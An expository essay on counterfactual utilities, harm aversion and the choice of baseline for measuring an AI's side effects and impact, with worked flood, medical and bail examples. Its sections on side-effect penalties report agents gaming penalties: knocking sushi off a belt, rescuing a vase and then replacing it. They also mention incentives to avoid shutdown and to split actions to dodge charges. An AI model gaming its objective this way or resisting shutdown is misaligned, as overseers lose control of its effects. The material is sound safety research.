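A court that compares simulated alternatives judges a decision after the event, but a decision-maker can also give weight in advance to what her other options would have led to. Suppose 40 houses in the town will flood if the council does nothing. Opening the gates would save 30 of them but flood 10 farmhouses beside the channel that would otherwise have stayed dry. Sandbags would save 20 houses in the town and flood nobody else. Either way, 20 houses flood, so a council that cares only about the number has no reason to prefer one plan. Many people would still choose the sandbags, because opening the gates would flood families who would otherwise have been safe.

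A standard utility *u*(*d*, *y*) depends on the decision *d* and the outcome *y* that follows. A counterfactual utility *u*(*d*; *y*₀, *y*₁) depends on the decision and both potential outcomes, including the one that never happens. It can therefore give a worse score to a flooded farmhouse that another decision would have saved than to a flooded house that no decision would have saved.

### Harm and benefit

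Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a way to build such a utility into an AI system. They started from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. To make this precise, they compare the action with a stated default, such as giving a patient no treatment. If *U* is her actual utility and *U*\* is the utility she would have had under the default, then

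harm = max(0, *U*\* − *U*) and benefit = max(0, *U* − *U*\*)

Nobody observes *U*\*, so the agent averages over its possible values. Let *a* be the action, *ā* the default, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*ā = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

The sum covers each outcome *y*\* the default might have had. The probabilities come from applying Pearl's three steps to a structural causal model. To find the expected harm of an action before taking it, the agent averages *h* over the action's possible outcomes.

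Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent recover in all. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If it is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered untreated and patients who would not, the results for 100 patients are:

| | Live either way | Saved | Killed | Die either way |
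|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

If living is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. But the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments, because treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore always willing to do more harm for an equal increase in benefit.

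To change this, they subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility:

*V* = *U* − λ*h*

The number λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.7. In general, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100 without its help, she loses $2,000. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from her expected return never makes the $10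 trade, even though that trade can only help her. If it is averse enough to risk, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's ups and downs as though it had caused them.

A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return, but it becomes cautious only when λ is large. Each extra multiple of the investment adds $100 to the expected return and only about $8.33 to the expected harm, so the assistant still multiplies by 20 until λ reaches about 12, above which it makes the trade.

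### A lower dose and a general theorem

Richens and colleagues also applied their objective to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a dose-response model that researchers had fitted to combined data from randomised trials. Here, a patient is harmed if her symptoms improve less than they would have on a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3. Near the best dose, giving up 2 per cent of the expected improvement cut the expected harm by 90 per cent.

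These figures depend on an assumption that we cannot check using the trials. In the model, a patient's improvement is the effect of the dose plus a random term. The random term would have been the same at any dose, so it cancels out when we compare the actual dose with zero. If changing the dose would also have changed the random term, the expected harm could be quite different.

Designers can penalise a dangerous treatment directly, without using counterfactuals, but this works only while that treatment remains the dangerous one. Suppose treatment 2 is the one that kills, so they score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The treatments then swap mechanisms, perhaps because the patients or the drugs have changed. Both recovery rates are still 80 per cent, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which now kills 10 patients in 100 who would have lived. Retraining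 does not help, because the outcomes look the same as before. If the designers instead score the two treatments alike, the agent has no reason to avoid the harmful one, before or after the swap.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a strictly harmful action can maximise that objective. The proof assumes that there are at least two alternatives to the default and that the user cares to some extent about outcomes as well as actions. An agent that maximises *V* with λ above zero never takes a strictly harmful action in any environment.

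This guarantee requires the agent to know the correct causal model. An agent that learned only from recovery rates could not detect the swap, so it would calculate harm using the old model and choose the wrong treatment too. The theorem shows that no objective without counterfactuals can express this kind of harm aversion in every environment, but it doesn't show that an agent with the right objective could find out which actions are harmful.

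### Russian roulette

Some statisticians think decision-makers should not use such utilities at all. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, quote Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" and wrote that it "should not be used in practice". They also cite Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud's objection that we have no direct evidence that groups such as "saved" and "killed" exist. A doctor who gives treatment 2 to 100 patients sees 20 deaths, but examining the bodies may not show which 10 patients would have lived otherwise.

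Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, are more sympathetic to the aim but argue that it can lead to absurd choices. A player has to spin the cylinder of a gun and fire it at himself. His present gun kills with probability 1/6, and he can switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. They score a life that the switch saves as +0.5 and a death that it causes as −1, to express the principle "first, do no harm". If the two guns' results are independent, the possibilities are:

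| Present gun | New gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |

The expected value of switching is

0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

So the player should keep the more dangerous gun. If 4,200 people followed this advice, about 700 would die instead of 600. The objective *V* gives the same result if the present gun is the default and λ is above 0.2 (for example, 1).

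The calculation assumes that a player who dies with the new gun might be someone who would have lived with the old one. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid on the meaning of counterfactuals, also treats the results of the two guns as independent. But nobody spins the gun that the player rejects. If Hájek is right about untossed coins, it is false to say of anyone killed by the new gun that he would have survived with the old one, so the third row of the table describes nobody.

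As a remedy, Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each potential outcome as a probability of survival instead of a definite life or death. Every player then has a 5/6 chance of surviving with the old gun and a 6/7 chance with the new one. Switching improves everyone's chances, so its value is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. The original method would give the same value if the new gun never killed anyone who would have survived the old one.

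Gelman and Mikhaeil would not apply the remedy everywhere. Suppose an antidote to a deadly snakebite fails only in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote fails only in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but now a definite group of patients would survive with the old antidote and die with the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil think that someone who wants to avoid harm could reasonably keep the old antidote, even though more people would die.

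The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, as with the antidotes, but the numbers are unrelated to anything the company cares about, so it may make sense to treat the losses as random. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the right choice depends on why one wanted to avoid harm.

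Koch and colleagues object that the original scores cover only definite lives and deaths, and that there are many ways to extend them to probabilities. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of survival with the old and new guns, one extension is

0.5(1 − *p*₀)*p*₁ − *p*₀(1 − *p*₁)

This agrees with the original scores whenever both chances are 0 or 1, but for the two guns it again gives −1/21. They also argue that, with two options, the remedy selects the one with the better chance of survival, so the extra weight on harm no longer has any effect. That is true of the guns, because everyone's chances are the same. If a new treatment improved some patients' chances and worsened others', Gelman and Mikhaeil could still count the second group's losses double.

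### Three treatments in a circle

Another objection is that avoiding harm can lead a doctor round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a reply also titled *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an imaginary case with three ways to treat latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible outcomes from 1, the worst, to 6, the best:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Still latent (4), for 5/6 |
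| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant disease (2), for 1/2 | Cured with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant disease (3), for 5/6 | Cured without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

A doctor follows the rule of switching to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm her, compared with the current one. If a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent, we can work out the probabilities as follows:

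- *Strong antibiotics against none.* The antibiotics do better if the patient would have died untreated, or if she would have stayed latent and they cure her. The probability is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 7/12.
- *Weak antibiotics against strong.* The weak ones do better if they cure her, or if she gets multidrug-resistant disease from them but would have got the extensively resistant kind from the strong ones. The probability is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 7/12.
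- *No treatment against weak antibiotics.* No treatment does better if she would stay latent without treatment and get multidrug-resistant disease with it. The probability is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36.

So the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. This happens even if a patient's outcomes under the three options are not independent. However those outcomes are related, the switch from weak antibiotics to no treatment helps at least two-thirds of patients, and each of the other two switches helps at least half.

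Sawant and Stensrud say the circle arises because the rule counts how many people are better or worse off, but not by how much. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing her some nausea. They prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circle because each treatment gets a single number. The ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

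The objection works against the doctor's rule but not against the objective *V*, which accounts for the size of each harm. Suppose the default is always the current treatment. An agent that maximises *V* switches only if the expected benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the expected harm. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility, so every switch increases expected utility, and a series of switches can never return to the first treatment. The agent may still stay with a treatment it should have abandoned, as in Russian roulette.

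### The same axioms with fuller outcomes

Both objections draw on the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that a person whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if she were maximising an expected utility. Roughly, the axioms are:

- *Completeness.* She can compare any two gambles.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
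- *Independence.* If she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion.
- *Continuity.* A small enough change in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think counterfactual utilities violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on how we describe the results of a gamble. If the only results are living and dying, the player who keeps the more dangerous gun violates the axioms. But we can let each result include the decision and all the potential outcomes. "He lives with the new gun and would have died with the old one" is then a different result from "he lives with the new gun and would have lived anyway". Koch and colleagues show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies unchanged to these fuller results, so preferences among them satisfy the four axioms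 exactly when they maximise some expected counterfactual utility.

The circle of treatments also disappears, because taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing is now a different option from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics. No option appears in more than one of the three comparisons, so the preferences don't violate transitivity. A doctor choosing among all three treatments at once can give each one a single number by using one utility that depends on all three potential outcomes.

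That solution has a drawback, which Koch and colleagues illustrate themselves. Suppose option *a* always succeeds and option *b* succeeds half the time. The utility of choosing *a* is 1 if a third option *c* would have failed and 0 if it would have succeeded. The utility of choosing *b* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If *c* has a 1/4 chance of success, *a* has an expected utility of 3/4 and *b* has 1/2, so the agent prefers *a*. If *c* has a 3/4 chance, the expected utility of *a* falls to 1/4 and the agent prefers *b*, although *a* and *b* are as likely to succeed as before. The axioms allow counterfactual utilities that behave like this, though not all of them do.

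Koch and colleagues also point out that people seem to care about outcomes they missed. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received fits both choices, because the first implies that $3,000 is worth more than 0.8 times as much as $4,000, and the second implies that it is worth less. A utility that also subtracts something for regret can fit both, because someone who gambles in the first choice and loses knows that she could have had $3,000 for certain. This evidence about how people choose doesn't settle whether they ought to choose that way.

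Koch and colleagues argue that the roulette utility can be reasonable, using the same numbers in a bail decision. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail, which may keep him in jail until trial. With release, 5/6 of people are not rearrested, and with bail 6/7 are not. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of people and causes one for about 12 per cent. Release therefore leads to slightly more rearrests, but a judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might still choose release, so the value of −1/21 no longer looks absurd in this case.

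However, bail also burdens everyone who has to pay it or go to jail, and the new gun has no such drawback. A judge with an ordinary utility would also choose release if she thought imposing bail was worse than a 1/42 increase in the risk of rearrest. The example would be better evidence for counterfactual utilities if people still favoured release when bail did not burden the arrested person.

### What the data can support

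Even a coherent utility is of little use if nobody can estimate its expected value. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove which ones researchers can estimate from a randomised trial, or from other data in which no hidden factor affects both decisions and outcomes. The utility has to be additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome:

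*u*(*d*; *y*₀, *y*₁, …) = *u*₀(*d*; *y*₀) + *u*₁(*d*; *y*₁) + …

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each term can be estimated separately. A trial measures how often each outcome follows each decision, which is enough to estimate a term that depends on only one potential outcome per person, but not one that depends on two potential outcomes of the same person.

Extra weight on harm requires exactly such a term. Let 1 stand for survival and 0 for death, and suppose a saved life scores *B* and a death that the treatment causes scores −*H*. The value of treating someone instead of not treating her is

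*B*(1 − *y*₀)*y*₁ − *H**y*₀(1 − *y*₁) = *B**y*₁ − *H**y*₀ + (*H* − *B*)*y*₀*y*₁

The last term depends on whether the same person would survive both with and without treatment. It vanishes only if *H* = *B*, which leaves the ordinary effect of the treatment. In the earlier trial, where 60 per cent of patients recovered with treatment and 50 per cent without it, setting *B* = 0.5 and *H* = 1 gives a value anywhere from −0.15 to 0.05, so the same data could support giving the treatment or withholding it. If we assume that the treatment never harms anyone, the last term becomes (*H* − *B*)*y*₀, which the data can determine, but then there is no harm to avoid.

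Koch and Imai show that, with only two options, every additive utility ranks them in the same way as some standard utility. Suppose a doctor subtracts a penalty *r*(*y*) that depends on the outcome of the option she did not choose. The sum *r*(*y*₀) + *r*(*y*₁) is the same whichever option she chooses, so adding it to the utility of both leaves their order unchanged. The penalty then cancels, leaving a bonus *r*(*y*) that depends only on the outcome of the chosen option.

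With three options, an additive utility can make a difference. In an example based on one of Koch and Imai's, a judge can release someone, supervise him or detain him until trial. A crime costs 10, supervision costs 1, and detention costs 3 and prevents all crime. The judge also adds a cost of 4 if she detains someone who would have committed no crime if released. In both of two groups, 70 per cent of people would commit no crime under supervision, but the groups differ in how they would behave if released. The expected costs are:

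| Would commit no crime if released | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 9 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 50 per cent | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The judge should detain people in the first group and supervise those in the second. A standard utility that treated the groups alike could not produce this result, because supervision has the same outcomes in both groups, and so does detention. Yet she can estimate all of these losses from data on how often people in each group commit crimes under each decision, but not an extra penalty for releasing people who would have committed a crime only if released, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes for the same person.

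### Inferring an AI system's estimate of harm

The same gap in the data makes it hard to find out how much harm an AI system expects to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about this from the system's decisions and their results. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal causal model, that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model, and that the model is right about the effects of each decision. For a utility of 0 or 1, they define the counterfactual harm gap between a decision *d* and a baseline decision *d*₀ as

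Ω = E[max(0, *Y*(*d*₀) − *Y*(*d*))]

The expectation comes from the system's internal model, so Ω is that model's probability that the person does badly under *d* but would have done well under *d*₀.

An observer can find only a range for Ω. The limits printed in the paper appear to be for a different quantity, the probability that the person would do well under both decisions. The limits that follow from the definition of Ω are the same ones that a perfect trial places on the proportion of patients a treatment harms.

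Suppose a medical AI system gives patients a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 50 to 80 per cent. Its internal model may imply that the treatment works like treatment 1 and kills nobody, or that it works like treatment 2 and kills one patient in ten, who would otherwise have lived. The system makes the same choices in both cases, so the observer can conclude only that Ω is between 0 and 0.2.

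An observer can learn even less about fairness. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system's model implies that someone would have fared equally well as a member of a different group, such as another race. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the model implying no difference, so observation alone can never establish that the model implies unfair treatment in this sense.

These results concern systems that maximise expected utility. A system that avoided harm for its own sake might reveal more, for instance by refusing one of two treatments with equal recovery rates. But its refusal would not show that it was right about which treatment was harmful.

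### Whether coherence is enough

Koch and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that counterfactual utilities are incoherent, but coherent preferences can still be bad ones. The axioms also exclude much less once each result includes everything that might have happened instead. Anyone whose choices seem circular can describe the options in more detail until none of them appears twice. Koch and colleagues leave it to the decision-maker, not the axioms, to determine which utility to use and how fully to describe the results. They think the statistician's job is to find the best decision for the utility she has chosen.

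The roulette player has a strong reason not to choose the utility that favours his present gun. Before anyone fires, each of the 4,200 players wants the gun that is less likely to kill him. Advising them to keep their present guns lowers every player's chance of survival in order to avoid harming them. Similarly, each snakebite patient would ask for the new antidote if nobody knew which genetic conditions the patients had, so Gelman and Mikhaeil have probably not found a case where it is reasonable to give harm extra weight.

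The farmhouses beside the channel are a better case for giving extra weight to harm. Their owners know before the council votes that opening the gates will flood their homes, and they gain nothing in return. The extra weight protects them from being flooded to keep the town safe.

The council could take account of this without knowing what would have happened to each house. It could use ordinary data to estimate each household's risk of flooding under each plan, given what it knows before the vote, and count any increase in risk double. Under this rule, the roulette players would switch guns, because the switch lowers everyone's risk, but the risk to the farmhouses would count heavily against opening the gates. The rule is close to Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, which Koch and colleagues found violates the independence axiom, and it has the same fault.

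Suppose one plan would lower the Smiths' risk by 30 percentage points and raise the Joneses' by 20, and a second plan would do the same with the families swapped. If the council counts increases double, each plan scores 30 − 40 = −10, so it rejects both. But tossing a coin to choose between them would lower each family's risk by 5 points on average, for a total score of +10. The council would therefore agree to toss the coin, then want to reject whichever plan the coin selected.

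## Choosing the world with which an AI's actions are compared

We can say that a decision raised someone's risk only by comparing it with an alternative. An agent's baseline is the alternative course of events we use for that comparison. The baseline was easy to name when the council only had to choose between open and shut gates. It is harder to name for a controlling AI, which is an AI system that settles outcomes people would otherwise settle. Such a system acts all the time, so "if it had acted differently" could mean many things.

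Suppose a controlling AI runs the town's gates through a storm, and 20 houses flood. No house was under water before the storm, so 20 are worse off than they were then. If the AI had done nothing, 60 houses would have flooded, so it saved 40. If experienced engineers had run the gates, only 10 would have flooded, so 10 more flooded with the AI in control. All three comparisons can be accurate. The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues proposed compares an action with a stated default, so it gives a different answer for each default.

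### Sushi and a vase

Much of the research on baselines comes from attempts to stop AI agents from causing side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty for changing the world. At each step, the agent receives

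*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the actual state after the action *a*ₜ, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable.

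Researchers tried three baselines in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, in which the sushi is whole, the agent lost reward if the customer ate the sushi, so it learned to knock the dish off the belt. With the same baseline, an AI that runs flood gates might flood a building site to stop people from finishing a bridge.

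If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has no incentive to stop the customer eating the sushi, because the customer eats it in the baseline too. This inaction baseline fails in a second gridworld, where a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, but is then penalized because the vase is intact and in the baseline it is broken. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and 15 steps remain. If it leaves the vase off the belt, it ends with 35 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 3 steps, it ends with 47. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back. An AI with this baseline could similarly protect a town from a flood and then let it flood the next day to avoid further penalties.

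A version of relative reachability that ignored reversible changes avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a more general solution, which Alexander Turner and others had proposed. It compares the world after each action with the world as it would have been if the agent had skipped only that action. Once the vase is off the belt, it is off in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

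This stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a vase on the belt as well. The remedy is to project both worlds forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare them at every later step. The comparison *k* steps ahead gets a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the vase would break after two steps, the weights from then on add up to γ². With γ = 0.9, the penalty for putting the vase on the belt is therefore 81 per cent of the penalty for smashing it at once.

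With this correction, the stepwise baseline and relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in both worlds. But Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has such a model outside a gridworld.

### When undoing is right and doing nothing is dangerous

An AI ought to undo some of its effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the robot closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline with forward projection penalizes the robot for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. If the penalty counts changes of every kind, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that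 would otherwise have broken.

The inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to close the door, but it also gives the other agent a reason to put its vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the role each action played in the task. Opening the door was a means to the robot's goal of shopping, whereas saving the vase was the other agent's goal. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, that a large reward could outweigh new side effects, and that an agent rewarded for waiting has a reason to avoid being switched off.

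Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that reversing an old change can do serious harm, because people may have made plans around it. If an AI has kept a field dry for ten years and families have built houses there, restoring the floods would be a disaster, even though the field would have flooded every year without the AI. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a short period and compares it with doing nothing during that period. The agent then has a reason to close the door but no reason to undo what it did years ago. This comparison still misses any harm that appears after the period ends.

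All these proposals treat inaction as safe, which it often isn't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as a side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that a penalty for departing from the baseline could even favour the crash, because taking one's hands off the wheel would be the least disruptive act. Comparing with inaction from the start does not help if the AI took over from a human driver at full speed. The designer could use a safe policy such as "follow the road" as the baseline, but someone has to write that policy for each task, which may be most of the work.

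### An AI that was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose a different baseline, the world in which the AI never starts. They were worried about very powerful systems with simple goals. An AI that wants only to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. They would give it the utility

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* is its score for the task, which has an upper limit, *R* is its impact on the world, which has none, and μ is the weight on impact.

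Armstrong and Levinstein define *R* by imagining that the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal arrives. The AI compares the probability of various outcomes given *X* with their probability given not-*X*, so nobody has to describe a single history that would have followed if the signal had been blocked. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, and they accept that a causal supposition might be better. The gas makes the difference between the two methods small, because a random blockage is evidence of hardly anything else.

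Comparing probabilities also handles accidents that nobody could foresee. In one of their examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Compared with the single history in which the AI stayed off, its impact was enormous. But if Alice had a 50 per cent chance of winning whether or not the AI was on, its impact on the election counts as zero. If it had campaigned for her and raised her chance to 90 per cent, the difference would be 0.4.

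The AI also has to ignore trivial differences, such as the position of every atom. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete list of their values, one possible measure is

*R* = max |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | not-*X*)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists. An AI that took over the world would presumably disturb some of these variables.

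A flaw in this formula is that *R* can be small even when the AI's effect is large. Suppose a million lists are equally likely if the AI is on, and a completely different million are equally likely if it is off. The AI has then changed everything, but no single list differs in probability by more than one in a million, so *R* is almost zero. Adding up the differences over all lists and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example and said that softer versions might work.

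A world where the AI failed to start would also be unusual, because its designers would notice the failure, doubt their calculations and probably try again the next day. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running, which keeps the two worlds alike except for what the AI decides to do.

Better prediction could make the penalty less useful. Errors in the starting state of a chaotic system grow quickly, so a weak AI cannot foresee how its movements will change next month's weather, and the two probabilities stay close. Lindner and colleagues warn that a system with a powerful physics engine would foresee more of these effects and find that almost all its possible actions have a large impact. It would then do nothing, unless its designers reduced the penalty's weight so much that the penalty no longer prevented real harm. Naiff and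 Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. Designers therefore have to choose variables that reflect what people care about, which they had hoped a general penalty would make unnecessary.

### Comparing distributions in SafeLife

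Wainwright and Eckersley built a test in which chaos is unavoidable. Their SafeLife worlds are grids that follow John Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Removing one cell can change a pattern far away, and some worlds contain "spawners" that create live cells at random. The agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns. The test measures how much it disturbs other patterns, which earn it no points.

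Two undisturbed runs of the same random world end up looking different, so a single history without the agent would be a poor baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let the world run for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished. They also run, for just as long, a copy in which the agent never acted. In both runs, they work out how often each square held each kind of cell during those 1,000 steps. They measure the side effect with an earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell's worth by *m* squares counts as tanh(*m*/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

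In a world without randomness, the score is zero if the agent changes nothing. With randomness, two runs without any agent still differ by about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly generated cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 4,000 steps.

The method assumes that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs would. This is reasonable for small grids, where patterns soon settle down or keep changing rapidly. It fails for a town, which does not keep returning to the state it was in on the night of the flood, so an engineer would have to simulate that night many times instead. Wainwright and Eckersley meant their comparison for testing agents, not for training them. The agents they trained completed their tasks but caused large side effects, and a simple penalty made them safe only in limited cases.

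### A default fixed by contract

If no baseline is right for every purpose, people can at least agree on one beforehand. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insuring AI agents one action at a time. Before an agent does anything with outside consequences, it pays a charge

*c*(*a*) = ρ(*L* if it does *a*) − ρ(*L* if it does *a*⁰)

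*L* is the eventual loss, and ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. In the simplest case, ρ gives the expected loss, but it can also give extra weight to disasters. The action *a*⁰ is a safe default that the contract assigns to *a*. It should serve the same purpose as *a* while committing the user to as little as possible. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve.

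Suppose an invoice has a 1 per cent chance of being a fraud that would cost $10,000, so paying it has an expected loss of $100. Waiting for approval has an expected cost of $20 in late fees. If ρ is the expected loss and waiting is the default, the charge for paying is $100 − $20 = $80. Fixing the default by contract prevents an operator from cutting the charge to $50 by claiming afterwards that the agent would otherwise have paid half the invoice, at an expected loss of $50.

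Each agent also has a budget. If a cautious estimate of an action's charge exceeds what is left, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person. Chen wants to stop agents from avoiding charges by splitting a large action into small ones, so the charge can depend on total exposure. Suppose the total charge for moving *E* thousand dollars is *E*². The charge for one payment of $10,000 is then 100. The charges for ten payments of $1,000 are 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19, which also add up to 100. If each payment were counted separately, the total would be only 10, so the contract has to define which actions must be counted together.

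Chen supports the scheme with proofs and leaves experiments to companion papers. He does not claim that the charge is uniquely correct. The charge depends on the default, on what the agent is assumed to do next, on ρ, on which actions the contract groups together and on the models used to predict losses. A baseline that the contract defines precisely can still be a bad one. For example, "Alert the duty engineer and leave the gates alone" could flood the town in a storm if the engineer is slow to respond, even though it sounds cautious. Many of Chen's other defaults also depend on a person, and working with the AI may have changed how good that person is at the job.

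### When people are out of practice

Suppose an AI has run the town's flood gates for ten years, and the staff who used to run them have had little to do. The yearly losses from flooding, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Who runs the gates | Yearly losses |
|---|---|
| The AI | 10 |
| Today's staff, who are out of practice | 40 |
| The staff, if they had never had the AI | 20 |

The AI's benefit is 40 − 10 = 30 compared with today's staff, and 20 − 10 = 10 compared with staff who never had the AI. The difference of 20 comes entirely from skills the staff lost because of the AI.

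Each figure is useful for a different decision. A council thinking of switching the AI off tomorrow should expect to lose 30 in the first year. If practice then halved the staff's extra losses each year, those extra losses would be 20, 10, 5 and so on, or 40 in total, on top of a permanent loss of 10 a year. A neighbouring town deciding whether to adopt the AI should start from a benefit of 10 a year, and take into account the extra losses it would face if it changed its mind later.

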